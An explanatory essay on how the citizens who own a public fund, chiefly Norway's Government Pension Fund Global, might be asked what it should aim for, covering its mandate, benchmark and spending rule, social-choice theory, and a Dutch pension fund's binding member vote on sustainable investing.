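# Asking citizen-owners what a public fund should aim for

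## What a public fund's objective contains and who sets it now

A public fund is a pool of investments that a state holds for its citizens. The money often comes from oil, gas or minerals, and the government invests part of that income instead of spending it at once. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, widely known as the oil fund, is one of the largest. It held NOK 21,268 billion at the end of 2025, according to *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Finance's yearly white paper to parliament.

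Politicians and officials currently decide what a public fund should aim for, and citizens have a say mainly through elections. Researchers, pension funds and some governments have also tried asking owners directly, through surveys, schemes that let investors direct the votes that come with their shares, panels drawn by lot (Norway held one in 2025), referendums and, most recently, AI systems that predict or summarise what people want. Whether the answers are useful depends on what a fund's manager needs to know, so this section starts with an objective already in force. It uses Norway's because the authorities publish it in detail, down to individual percentage limits.

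### An owner who cannot sell

A citizen-owner is a person who owns an equal, unsellable share of a public fund by being a citizen. The term does not imply legal ownership. Under section 1 of the Norwegian Government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the assets ultimately belong to the State, and under section 8 nobody can sue the fund itself. Citizens benefit through government spending. The Ministry of Finance estimates that transfers from the fund will pay for about 27 percent of the central government budget in 2026. The fund comes to some NOK 3.8 million for each of Norway's roughly 5.6 million inhabitants, but no one has an account in it or can withdraw that sum, borrow against it or leave it to their children.

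Unlike a citizen-owner, a mutual fund investor chooses her fund, holds a stake as large as the money she put in, and can sell if she dislikes what the manager does. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) look at the giant American index funds, which buy all the companies in a market index. They count the old advice that unhappy investors should sell among the inadequate answers to complaints about the managers' power. A citizen-owner doesn't have even that option, and she would not be paid her share if she emigrated.

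Members of a pension fund fall somewhere in between. Many cannot leave while they keep their job, but each has her own claim, based on her pay and contributions, and a date when payments begin. A citizen-owner has the same share as her neighbour and no date when payments begin.

Some of the fund's owners are not yet born. The Act names both current and future generations as beneficiaries, and the Ministry of Finance (2022) called the fund "an intergenerational fund". Surveys can reach only the living. This may do little harm on many investment questions, since living and future Norwegians both gain from a higher return, but it matters more when deciding how much to withdraw each year, because their interests conflict.

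### From parliament to the portfolio

The chain of command has four main links. The Storting, Norway's parliament, passes the Act, endorses the decisions that matter most for return and risk, and must approve every transfer from the fund to the budget. The Ministry of Finance is the formal manager. It deposits the money with Norges Bank, the central bank, and issues the mandate, the legal document in which a fund's owner sets its manager's objective and limits. The bank's Executive Board then writes a narrower mandate for the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management, the bank's investing arm. Below the chief executive, each portfolio also has a mandate, whether the bank's own staff or an outside firm runs it.

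The Executive Board must also advise the ministry on strategy and on changes to the mandate, so the manager can influence its own instructions. The ministry therefore requires the people at the bank who prepare such advice to be independent of those whose results could depend on it.

The wording of the fund's objective changes slightly between the Act and the instructions to those who manage the fund. Section 2 of the Act sets the aim as "the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk" and requires the fund's managers to act responsibly within it. The Storting repeated this wording in a resolution of 4 November 2025 and added that the wealth should grow and last. The Ministry of Finance (Finansdepartementet) quotes the resolution in *Midlertidige endringer av det etiske rammeverket mv. for Statens pensjonsfond utland*. Finansdepartementet's *Mandat for forvaltningen av Statens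 pensjonsfond utland* (2010), whose current text includes changes of 7 November 2025, instructs the bank to seek the highest possible return after costs, measured in the currencies of its benchmark, within the limits that apply. This clause omits "acceptable level of risk" and relies on the limits to control risk. The chief executive's version, in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*, is nearly the same.

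Between the first text and the second, a political judgement about risk became a set of percentages, the most important of which is in the benchmark index.

### The benchmark and the room to depart from it

A benchmark index is a hypothetical portfolio against which the owner compares the real one. Norway's consists of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. For the shares, the ministry starts from a global FTSE Russell index and multiplies the market value of North American shares by 1, of shares from developed European markets other than Norway by 2.5, and of everything else by 1.5. Even so, the United States accounts for slightly more than half of the whole benchmark. The bonds come from Bloomberg indices, with 70 percent in a government part and 30 percent in a corporate part. Changes in share prices move the share portion away from 70 percent, and the ministry's rules require a return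 to 70 if the difference exceeds two percentage points at the end of a month.

According to the Ministry of Finance, the Storting showed what level of risk it considers acceptable by endorsing that equity share. This is the closest anyone has come to defining "acceptable".

The bank may depart from the benchmark within a limit, which Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment strategy* gives as an expected relative volatility, or tracking error, of 1.25 percent. Tracking error here is the expected standard deviation of the yearly gap between the fund's return and the benchmark's. If the gaps followed a bell curve around zero, a fund at the limit would finish within 1.25 percentage points of its benchmark in about two years out of three. In 2025 the fund finished 0.28 points below its benchmark, but over the past twenty years it has beaten it by an average of 0.12 points a year.

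The Ministry of Finance estimates that about 97 percent of the fund's value comes from the money the state paid in and the return on the benchmark. Asking the owners about the benchmark therefore concerns far more of the fund's value than asking them about the manager's skill at picking companies.

### The spending rule

The bank has no say in how much the state withdraws, and the Act sets no percentage. Spending is restrained by a guideline that ties withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected real return (its return after inflation), which the ministry now estimates at 3 percent. The ministry says withdrawals should be well below that in a normal year, to keep a reserve for a deep recession or a fall in the markets.

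The figure was 4 percent when the rule was introduced in 2001, according to *When Norway rewrote the fiscal rule* (2025), from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). In 2014, with interest rates down worldwide and oil income due to taper off, the government asked a commission led by NHH professor Øystein Thøgersen to review the rule. The commission recommended 3 percent, which the government adopted in 2017. Based on the fund's value at the end of 2025, the difference is about NOK 213 billion a year.

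The 3 percent figure is a forecast of the real return, and experts are the right people to debate it. The decision to spend only that return, and so preserve the capital's purchasing power for later generations, belongs to the owners. A citizen who tells an interviewer that the state should withdraw 5 percent may expect higher returns than the ministry does or may care less about people in 2080, and the interviewer cannot tell which from that answer alone.

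### Five decisions, not one

Owners could have a view on five decisions about the fund: its purpose, payout, risk, exclusions and use of its votes. A single question about "the goals of the fund" would combine all five.

The ministry has chosen to treat long-term saving as the fund's only aim and holds that political priorities belong in the state budget. *The Norwegian Oil Fund in a Warming World* (2021) describes the current thinking as being that Norwegians alive today benefit from public spending and later ones from a bigger fund. The article finds this too narrow in light of climate change, because people also have non-financial interests, and calls for more public deliberation about both financial and non-financial interests. The ministry would presumably reply that the Storting can spend the fund's money on the climate, or on anything else, through the budget. The disagreement is then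 about whether a richer fund can later make up for the damage its own investments helped cause. Experts can inform that question, but part of it is about what people value.

Exclusions are assets the fund may not own, whatever they would earn. The ministry's mandate excludes Norwegian securities, crude oil producers, offshore drilling companies and Russian assets. Other exclusions follow from ethical guidelines on what companies make and how they behave. In November 2025 the ministry replaced these guidelines with temporary ones pending a review.

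Another decision is how to vote the fund's shares. Shareholders may vote at a company's meetings, for instance on who sits on the board or on proposals from other shareholders. A fund's manager ordinarily casts these votes on behalf of everyone whose money is in the fund, which is called proxy voting. In Norway the bank votes independently of the ministry, so a minister cannot tell it how to vote at a particular company. When the bank lends out shares, it must always keep at least one voting share in each company so that it can still express a view. Citizen-owners are therefore further from these votes than from the other four decisions, where they can at least vote for a party that promises something else.

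### What a usable objective must state

The Norwegian objective of the "highest possible return" still leaves the manager decisions to make, partly because it does not specify the period over which to maximise return. Larry Fink, the head of the asset manager BlackRock, has argued that his firm's only responsibility is to maximise return. Hart and colleagues answer that this would remove all discretion only if investors cared about nothing else and if maximising return were like maximising a mathematical function.

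An objective that a manager can follow without guessing has to state five things: what counts, the trade-off rate (how much expected return owners would give up for one more unit of something else they value), the limits, the time period, and the measures owners can use to check whether the manager has done as they asked. Norway's mandate covers some of these better than others.

| Part of the objective | What the ministry has fixed | What it leaves to judgement |
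|---|---|---|
| What counts | Return after costs, in the benchmark's currencies | What "responsible" management adds to return |
| Trade-off rate | Nothing directly; the 70 percent equity share implies one for risk | Return against emissions, human rights or anything else |
| Limits | Shares 60–80 percent of the fund, bonds 20–40, unlisted property up to 7, unlisted renewable energy infrastructure up to 2; deviation 1.25 points; at most 10 percent of the votes in one company, with exceptions for property and renewable energy | Further limits, for example on credit and liquidity, which the bank's board sets |
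| Time period | No number | A "long" horizon |
| Measures | Return against the benchmark; risk by a method that the ministry approves | How well the bank does on responsible investment |

The trade-off rate is the weak spot. One can try to read the rate for risk back from the equity share. A textbook rule that goes back to the economist Robert Merton gives the best portion of a portfolio to hold in shares as

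w = μ / (γσ²)

where μ is the extra yearly return that the owner expects from shares over a safe asset, σ is the standard deviation of that return, and γ is the owner's aversion to risk. In the simplest version of the model, γ/2 is the trade-off rate itself, the return that the owner would give up to be rid of one unit of variance. Suppose σ is 16 percent, for illustration. If the owner expects shares to earn 3 points more than the safe asset, a 70 percent share implies a γ of about 1.7. If she expects 5 points more, it implies about 2.8. The rule is crude here, since bonds are not perfectly safe and the Norwegian state has other wealth and other debts to think of. But the same 70 percent fits fairly bold owners who expect little of shares and more cautious owners who expect a lot. Asking citizens for their preferred equity share would therefore mix up taste and forecast in the same way as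 asking them for a payout.

Risk is the only part of the objective with a number to work back from. The ministry's mandate requires the bank to base its responsible investment work on a long-term goal that companies in the portfolio align their activities with global net zero emissions. The Act requires responsible management to be consistent with the financial objective. Neither specifies how much return the bank may give up for the net zero goal. The ministry avoids the question with a premise in the mandate that good long-term returns depend on sustainable development. That may well be true of the world economy as a whole, but it is little help in deciding what to do about one company whose emissions are profitable.

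Limits are much easier to write down, and they amount to an extreme trade-off rate, because no return, however large, would permit the bank to buy an oil producer. Where the ministry gave no figure, the bank's board, rather than an elected politician, has chosen one. For example, the share portfolio must overlap with the benchmark by at least 60 percent, and the expected shortfall, which is the average lag behind the benchmark in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, should not exceed 3.75 percent a year.

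The missing time period does limited harm. A manager told to do well over one year would normally want a different portfolio from one told to do well over thirty, but a manager who has to stay this close to a fixed benchmark has little room to act on the difference. The omission would start to matter if the manager had more freedom, especially if an AI manager had to work from the text alone.

The mandate has strict rules for measuring return. The bank must calculate it by an international standard and get an outside valuation of its unlisted property and infrastructure at least once a year. It must also test the portfolio against climate scenarios, including 1.5 degrees of warming, to estimate what climate change could do to the fund. But the chapter on responsible investment sets no target figure for the fund's effect on the climate and no date for the net-zero goal, so a citizen-owner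 who cares about that goal has no agreed way to tell whether the bank is getting closer to it.

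## What theory says about combining owners' preferences

Norway's ministry has the fund aim only for return and leaves every other aim to the state budget. The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this division of labour, though he was writing about private companies. If his argument also holds for a public fund, there is little point in asking citizen-owners about anything except risk and payout, because they would all want the highest return and could decide later what to do with it. If it doesn't, owners will want different things, and somebody needs a rule for combining their answers into one objective.

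### Friedman's argument for return alone

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Friedman (1970) argues that an executive works for the company's owners and should run it as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending the owners' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the workers' if wages fall. Any of these people could have spent that money on the same cause, so the executive changes something only if he spends it differently from how they would have. In Friedman's view, this amounts to taxing them and deciding where the tax goes.

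Friedman also argues that taxing and spending are jobs for government because voters, legislatures and courts can control it. Company executives are not elected, and they don't learn how to fight inflation or poverty by running a company. To people who find politics too slow, he replies that they have failed to persuade a majority and now want to get their way without one. He applies the same reasoning to shareholders who press a company to do good, since other shareholders must then pay for causes they may not support.

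Two of his remarks change how the argument applies to a public fund. He allows that owners may want something other than money, as the founders of a hospital do, and says a manager should then pursue that. He also writes that if managers are to serve social aims with other people's money, "political machinery" must choose the aims. He meant this as a reason for companies not to pursue social aims. But a public fund already belongs to the state, its owners never chose to join, and a vote open to all of them would be the kind of democratic procedure he accuses activists of avoiding. His complaint would still apply to a survey that only enthusiasts answered.

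The step in which each owner gives her profit to the cause she prefers applies less well to a public fund. Citizen-owners receive no dividend, so only the state can give the money away. The question is then again whether a richer fund can later make up for the damage its investments helped cause.

### When harm is cheaper to prevent than to repair

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, the economists Hart and Zingales (2017) accept that a company should serve its owners, but deny that its market value measures how well it does so. They suggest that a consumer who would pay $100 to prevent $120 of pollution would want a company she partly owns to do the same. They agree with Friedman that companies should leave charitable donations to shareholders, who can give just as effectively themselves. They disagree with him when the same activity produces both profit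 and damage and the owners cannot undo the damage.

Hart and Zingales give the example of a company that can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution, or $100 while causing none, so preventing the pollution costs $50. If repairing the damage costs $60, owners who take the higher profit and pay for the clean-up are left with $90, which is less than the clean company would have paid them. If the clean-up cost only $30, they would be left with $120, and Friedman's advice would be right. For many kinds of harm, owners can't buy a clean-up at all. Hart and Zingales doubt that anyone can reverse an oil-drilling project, and they suspect that donating Walmart's profits to gun control does less than ending its sales of high-capacity magazines.

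Hart and colleagues apply the argument to a proposal by the charity Oxfam that Pfizer and Moderna share their COVID-19 vaccine patents with African countries. It won 27.3 percent of the votes at Pfizer's shareholder meeting and 24 percent at Moderna's. On Friedman's reasoning, a shareholder who cared about unvaccinated Africans should have voted no, collected her profit and donated it. Hart and colleagues answer that a monopolist charges more than a dose costs to make and therefore sells fewer doses. Even if the shareholders donated all their extra profit from Africa to buy vaccines there, they would save fewer lives than the companies could by supplying vaccines at cost.

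This comparison assumes that sharing patents would have led to cheap doses. Hart and colleagues themselves say that most investors could not answer whether it would, what it would cost, or how it would affect recruiting scientists. The two percentages are also weak evidence of what the owners wanted, because fund managers cast many of the votes.

Friedman's other defence of profit as the goal is that companies can leave such harms to government. Hart and Zingales concede that profit would be the right goal if governments made companies pay for all the damage they do, but think governments rarely manage this. The defence is even weaker for a fund that invests abroad, because Norway's parliament cannot tax or regulate a polluter in another country.

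The remaining objection is that a company that gives up profit is taxing the owners who wanted it. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, reply that no choice is neutral. If the owners who care only about money win and the company goes on dumping plastic waste, the owners who mind the waste suffer a harm that they did not agree to either. One group will be overruled in either case, so the question is how to decide which. Hart and Zingales (2017) describe a fund-level vote as the only workable answer for people who must belong to a fund, such as California's public employees.

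### Owners who are also customers

Return can be a poor goal even for owners who care only about themselves. Suppose a fund owns a country's only producer of some good on behalf of ten citizens with equal shares. Each citizen wants at most one unit, and they value it at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5. At a price P, the company sells roughly Q = 10 − P units, and each unit costs 2 to make.

If the company charges 2, eight citizens buy. The company makes no profit, but the goods are worth 32 more to the buyers than they paid, a gain economists call consumer surplus. A company told to maximise return charges 6 instead. Four citizens buy, the profit is 4 × (6 − 2) = 16, and the consumer surplus falls to 8. Counting the profit, the citizens' total gain falls from 32 to 24. The manager's accounts show the profit of 16 but not the 24 that customers lost.

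Hart and Zingales regard this effect as minor for ordinary companies. They know of no case in which shareholders pushed a company to cut prices because they were also its customers. Their view is reasonable for an investor who owns a tiny share of a carmaker and buys a car every ten years, but it is less convincing for a fund that owns most of the firms its citizens buy from.

How much it matters depends on the overlap between owners and customers. If the fund owns a share s of the company and its citizens make up a share c of the customers, the monopoly price changes the citizens' total by 16s − 24c, so they lose whenever c is more than two thirds of s. Norway's fund has very little overlap, because it is not allowed to own Norwegian securities and Norwegians are less than a thousandth of the world's population. Its owners may well gain from high prices that foreigners pay. A Norwegian who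 objects to those prices does so for the foreigners' sake, so her preferences reflect her values as well as her own financial interest.

A fund that holds shares in competing companies also has a reason to prefer that they compete less. Economists disagree on whether such ownership reduces competition in practice. José Azar and colleagues estimated that shareholders with stakes in several airlines had raised prices on US domestic flights by 3 to 7 percent, but Patrick Dennis and colleagues attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares instead.

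The ten citizens also disagree when they hold equal shares. Each receives 1.6 from the monopoly profit. The four who value the good least prefer this to a low price of 2, because they would gain little or nothing from buying at that price. The other six prefer the low price. According to Hart and Zingales, owners would all favour the highest market value if no company could influence prices, if investors could trade every kind of risk, and if companies did no uncompensated harm to anyone. When these conditions don't hold, owners may disagree and need to vote.

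### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose a fund's owners fall into three equal groups, and the fund can have one main goal: the highest return (R), a cleaner climate (C) or cheap housing at home (H). The first group ranks them R, C, H, the second C, H, R, and the third H, R, C. Two thirds of the owners prefer R to C, two thirds C to H, and two thirds H to R. Every goal loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the fund first holds a vote between R and C and then puts the winner against H, housing wins. If it starts with C and H and then puts the winner against R, return wins.

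The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. They need not be common, but nobody can rule one out in advance. If every citizen in a large electorate ranked three goals at random, a cycle would occur about 9 times in 100, and real opinions are usually less random than that.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Take a finite group of at least two people who each rank at least three options, with ties allowed. A rule has to turn their rankings into one common ranking, which must compare every pair of options and contain no cycles. In the theorem's now standard form, the rule should meet four conditions:

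- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone strictly prefers X to Y, the common ranking puts X above Y.
- The common order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where anyone places a third option.
- There is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting between pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. Points systems avoid cycles but break the third condition. Suppose each citizen's first choice gets two points and her second choice gets one. If 60 of 100 citizens rank return first, climate second and housing third, and the other 40 rank climate first, housing second and return third, climate wins with 140 points to 120 for return and 40 for housing. Without housing on the ballot, which nobody ranked first, return beats climate by 60 votes to 40. Whoever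 decides what goes on the ballot can therefore change the winner even if no citizen changes her opinion.

The theorem doesn't show that voting is pointless, but it does mean that a fund must give up one of the four conditions, and the fund ought to know which. Hart and Zingales play down the problem, observing that countries hold elections despite Arrow's theorem and could use better voting methods. They were more careful in their 2017 paper, where they conceded that market value might be justified as the second-best goal if owners' social preferences differ enough. That goal would at least be simple, but in the cycle above, return is one of the three contested goals, and making it the default overrules the two thirds who would rather have housing.

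### Questions with an order to them

The most useful way out is to stop requiring the rule to handle every possible combination of views. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting works well if the options lie on one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Five citizens might want the state to withdraw 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6 percent of the fund a year. The middle figure, 3, beats any other in a direct vote. Against 4 it gets the votes of the three who want 3 or less, and against 2.5 it gets the votes of the three who want 3 or more. The citizen who wants 6 percent gains nothing by claiming to want 10, because the middle figure would still be 3.

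Payout and the equity share fit this pattern fairly well, but exclusions often don't. A citizen may most want the fund to keep its shares in oil companies and use them to press for change, next prefer selling them all, and like selling half least. If enough people rank the options this way, cycles can return. Cycles also tend to return when one vote covers several dimensions at once. In 1976 Richard McKelvey showed that when options differ in two or more respects, a chair who controls the order of majority votes can generally steer honest voters to almost any outcome.

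Majority voting is hard to fault when there are only two options, as in a vote on a single shareholder proposal, because no cycle can arise. The remaining difficulty is that whoever chooses the two options has agenda power.

### Majorities that contradict each other

This suggests splitting a fund's objective into simple questions and putting them to owners one at a time. Christian List and Philip Pettit found a problem with this approach. Suppose three citizens agree that the state should withdraw no more than 3 percent a year if and only if two statements are true: the fund should keep its real value for later generations, and its real return will be no more than 3 percent.

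| | Keep the fund's real value | Real return will be 3 percent at most | Withdraw 3 percent at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bjørn | Yes | No | No |
| Cecilie | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each citizen's answers are consistent, the majority's answers conflict. Most citizens want to preserve the fund, most expect a return of 3 percent at most, and most want to withdraw more than that. A manager cannot act on all three majority views.

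List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem for questions linked in this way. No rule can always produce complete and consistent collective answers if it accepts every consistent set of individual answers, treats all people alike, and settles each question by the same method, using only the answers to that question.

A fund should drop the condition that every question be settled separately. It can ask owners about the reasons and derive the conclusion, or ask only about the conclusion and leave the reasons open. The first approach suits a fund better because owners can then set the aim while experts supply the forecast, as with the spending rule. In the example, this gives a limit of 3 percent, which two of the three citizens did not want. They would be right to complain, and the fund should tell them beforehand how it will use their answers.

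### Counting how much owners care

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order in which people rank options. If owners also state how much return they would give up for a goal, a fund can in principle add up the amounts, and the theorem as stated above no longer applies.

In Hart and Zingales, the illustration is a vote at the retailer Costco on ending the use of antibiotics in raising its chickens, a practice that breeds resistant bacteria. The change costs the company 120 and is worth 180 to the public. Three shareholders own a third each, and each puts some weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the welfare of others. A shareholder loses 40 herself, while others gain 180 less the 80 that her fellow shareholders lose. She votes for the change if

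−40 + λ(180 − 80) > 0

or λ > 0.4. Let the three weights be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The motion fails by two votes to one. But by her own reckoning the first shareholder would have been better off by 50, and the others worse off by only 10 each, so she could have compensated both and had plenty left. The majority vote ignored how much she cared.

Using amounts is difficult because people have reason to exaggerate them. Hart and Zingales leave it to future research to design a method that rewards honest answers, and accept voting as a reasonable second best. A krone also means less to a rich citizen than to a poor one, so adding up kroner favours the causes of the rich.

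In the same example, if 100 shareholders hold 1 percent each, a yes vote costs each of them only 1.2, and anyone with a λ above about 0.02 votes for the change. With millions of owners, each stake is so small that almost any concern for others is enough, which would make citizen-owners very willing to give up return for the public good. But in their 2017 paper Hart and Zingales assumed that a small shareholder feels responsible only for her own portion of the harm. λ then has to exceed 120/180, or two thirds, however many owners there are. So a proposal that passes easily under one assumption needs a strongly altruistic majority under the other, and only evidence about how people actually vote can settle which assumption is closer to the truth.

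### One person one vote, or one share one vote

Companies give votes to shares, so an investor with twice the money has twice the votes. Hart and colleagues propose panels of investors drawn by lot, with the lottery weighted by money invested but an equal vote for everyone drawn. In a fund where every citizen owns one equal share, counting people and counting shares give the same result. The difference matters again when the fund votes at a company, because votes there are counted by share.

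Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2025), in *Voting on Public Goods*, model what happens when the same households vote both as citizens and as shareholders. They first elect a government, which subsidises a public good, such as lower emissions, at the level the median citizen wants. Companies then decide how much of the public good to provide, either by maximising profit, as Friedman wanted, or by following a shareholder vote. The decisive voter in that vote is the median shareholder, counted by money invested rather than by head. The subsidy is imperfect because the government cannot tell useful spending from waste and pays for both.

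Let Γc be the median citizen's eagerness for the public good, measured as her benefit from it divided by her stake in the companies, and let Γs be the same for the decisive shareholder. The cost of providing the good is φ, and δ measures how easily companies can collect the subsidy for waste. Each company then provides

x = Γc / ((1 + δ)φ) if it maximises profit,

x = (Γc + δΓs) / ((1 + δ)φ) if shareholders vote.

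If δ is zero, the two are equal. Citizens who see shareholders pushing companies to do more vote for a lower subsidy, so the shareholder vote changes nothing. This result also requires that taxes and subsidies do not redistribute money between households.

If subsidies cause waste, the result depends on how much the two people who decide differ. With φ at 1, δ at 0.5, Γc at 6 and many companies, the median citizen would choose 6 units per company if subsidies caused no waste.

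| Who decides in the company | Subsidy per unit | Public good per company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 4 | 4 |
| Shareholder vote, Γs = 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Shareholder vote, Γs = 9 | −2 | 7 |

Moderately concerned shareholders improve matters because companies provide more of the good with a smaller subsidy and less waste. Very eager shareholders lead companies to provide too much, and voters respond with a policy that penalises providing it. Döttling and colleagues call this a backlash. The European Corporate Governance Institute's review of the paper compares it with recent laws in some American states against investing on environmental and social grounds. The resemblance is suggestive, but the model has not been tested against those laws, which may have other causes.

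Concern for the climate may grow with wealth, which would make rich shareholders more willing to support climate action. But they also bear more of its cost because they own more of the company, and this makes them less willing. Unequal votes therefore do harm only where the preferences of rich and poor shareholders differ enough, and theory alone does not determine how much they differ.

Handing votes back to individual investors, known as pass-through voting, can make the imbalance worse. Döttling and colleagues imagine a company whose three largest owners hold 25, 20 and 15 percent, while forty small owners hold 1 percent each. If everyone votes directly and the three large owners agree, they can outvote the small ones 60 to 40. If the third owner and the forty small ones invest through a fund instead, the fund has 55 percent of the votes, enough to decide the outcome. The small owners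 hold 40 of those 55 points, so a fund that follows its investors' wishes will vote the way the small owners want. They lose this advantage if the fund's manager votes mainly by his own opinions.

In this model, if a public fund held every company on behalf of all citizens equally, the median citizen would also be the decisive shareholder. Γs would then equal Γc, the subsidy would fall to zero, and companies would provide exactly the 6 units she wants without any waste. Norway's fund is far from this position because its mandate keeps most of its stakes small, and nearly all the people who work for the companies it invests in or live beside their factories vote in other countries. Even if most Norwegians support a proposal, an American company would see it as the wish of one foreign shareholder, and American voters, who have no share in the fund, can respond by passing their own laws.

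## Surveys, and votes by pension members with money at stake

In Hart and Zingales's model, whether owners vote for a cleaner company depends on how much they care about other people. Nobody can work that out from theory, so researchers ask people. A fund's manager can use the answers only if they give a trade-off rate, such as the return an owner would give up to avoid one tonne of emissions.

### From an answer to a rate

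The quickest method is to ask people how much yearly return they would give up for a fund with lower emissions. This produces a number directly, but people lose no money by giving a generous answer in a survey, and few know what such a number means. Over thirty years, giving up a seemingly trivial 0.2 percentage points of a 3 percent yearly return shrinks a person's savings by almost 6 percent.

Researchers can instead describe two portfolios and let people choose. Suppose portfolio A should earn 3 percent a year and finances 100 tonnes of emissions, while B earns less and finances 80. The researchers show different people different returns for B. If half of them choose B when it earns 2.9 percent, the person in the middle gives up 0.1 points for 20 tonnes, or 0.005 points per tonne. With more portfolios, they can fit a model of the probability that someone chooses B:

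P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aΔr + bΔe))

Here Δr is B's return minus A's, Δe is the emissions that B avoids compared with A, and a and b measure how strongly each affects people's choices. The trade-off rate is b/a. Respondents don't have to name a price themselves, a task most people find hard.

These choices are still hypothetical, and people tend to spend imaginary money more freely than their own. Reviewing earlier experiments, John List and Craig Gallet (2001) found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a much smaller overstatement, with a median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments of 1.35. Researchers can address this by carrying out what people choose. Bauer, Ceccarelli and colleagues did so with clients of a large British pension fund, in an investment game with real consequences. According to *Measuring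 sustainability of pension with investment game*, a summary by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, 3,700 clients each had £1,000 to invest and chose sustainable investments more often than traditional ones.

Each player in that game decided only about her own £1,000. A vote on a shared fund is a closer parallel to asking citizen-owners, because a citizen-owner's choice would bind everyone else in the fund.

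### A binding question for Dutch shop workers

*Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, by Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, describes how the board of Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for the Dutch retail sector, let members decide part of the fund's investment policy in a vote. The fund managed €20.8 billion in 2018. Members have to contribute through their employer, and if the fund does badly, it can cut pensions and raise contributions. In eight of the ten years before the vote, it did not raise pensions in line with inflation.

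The fund was already pressing companies to improve on three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals: climate action, decent work and economic growth, and peace, justice and strong institutions. In June 2018 the researchers emailed 24,776 active members and asked whether the fund should add a fourth, responsible consumption and production. A yes meant that the fund would talk to companies more often and about more subjects, without selling any shares. The board guaranteed that it would follow the majority's choice, and 86 percent of the voters correctly answered a question checking whether they understood this.

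The researchers offered only two options, plus "no opinion", because with three, a member might vote for her second choice to block her third. They also tested whether the wording mattered. Some members decided whether to add the fourth goal, while others read that the future policy would include it and decided whether to leave it out. The two groups did not differ significantly.

Of the 1,669 people who voted, 67.9 percent wanted four goals, 10.8 percent wanted three and 21.2 percent had no opinion. Only 6.7 percent of those invited took part, so the result depends on who they were. Voters were about eight years older than the average active member and earned about €3,000 more a year. Older and richer voters were less keen on the fourth goal, so these differences probably lowered support for it. The green party GroenLinks had a larger share of supporters among the voters than in the 2017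 election (14.0 against 9.1 percent), and the populist PVV had a smaller share (5.1 against 13.1 percent), though some PVV supporters may have preferred not to name their party. A majority wanted four goals among supporters of every party with enough voters to judge, except the right-wing Forum voor Democratie. This is reassuring, but party supporters who voted may still differ from those who didn't.

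The board kept its promise, and the fund held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before. The fund also acted on a question whose result it had not promised to follow, in which 74.4 percent favoured investing more in companies with high environmental, social and governance scores and less in those with low ones. In February 2019 it adopted a new benchmark for its shares in developed markets, which made up about a third of its assets. The benchmark gives companies more or less weight according to their scores on the four goals. Members had not said how far the weights should move, so the fund had to decide that itself.

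### Would members have answered differently if nothing depended on it?

The researchers put the same question, without the guarantee, to another 24,776 members. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2018) reported no difference between real and hypothetical answers, with 66.7 percent of 3,256 participants in favour. In *Get Real! Your Pension Fund Participants Want to Invest More Sustainably*, a joint summary by the fund and the university, Upperman, Groot and colleagues call this clear evidence that members meant what they said. The published article leaves out the hypothetical group, whose results are available on request. If the 66.7 percent covers both groups, support in the hypothetical group was about 65 percent, slightly below the real vote, whereas hypothetical answers usually overstate support.

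People exaggerate in hypothetical questions because they don't have to pay, but neither group in this survey saw a price. The researchers told voters that return would not be the only consideration and deliberately gave no figure for costs or benefits, partly because studies disagree about them. Without a price, there was little to exaggerate, so the groups' matching answers don't show that people would answer honestly if given one.

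Each voter also had little influence on the result. To check whether this mattered, Bauer and colleagues asked members to predict the outcome. Those who expected a close vote supported the fourth goal about as often as the rest (73.6 against 70.4 percent). But even a member who expected 5,000 others to vote, each equally likely to go either way, had only about a 1 in 90 chance of deciding the outcome, so the "real" vote was nearly hypothetical for everyone. The researchers answer that turnout in political elections is usually high even though a vote there is far less likely to be decisive (about 1 in 15,000 votes in American state legislative elections). Support also fitted members' politics, at 91.5 percent among voters for the Party for the Animals and 55.0 percent among PVV voters. That suggests they answered sincerely, but it doesn't show how much they would pay.

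### What members thought it would cost

The survey stated no cost, so its evidence on whether members would give up return depends on what they expected each option to earn. When asked which option would earn more, 14.8 percent said three goals, 17.3 percent said four, 25.4 percent expected no difference and 42.5 percent didn't know. Among those who thought four goals would earn less, 57.7 percent still voted for four. This is the study's main evidence that members would give up return, and it comes from about 120 people.

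In June 2020 the researchers returned to the fund with better questions. They told 3,186 members what the fund had done since the vote, then asked whether they agreed with the more intensive talks and the new weighting of shares, and how each would affect their own pension. Of all respondents, 56.5 percent supported the talks and 77.1 percent the weighting, but support depended on how much they expected to lose.

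| Expected effect on own pension | Support for talks with companies | Support for weighting shares by score |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| A bit lower | 59.4% | 78.3% |
| Much lower | 26.7% | 38.7% |
| Don't know | 46.0% | 61.6% |

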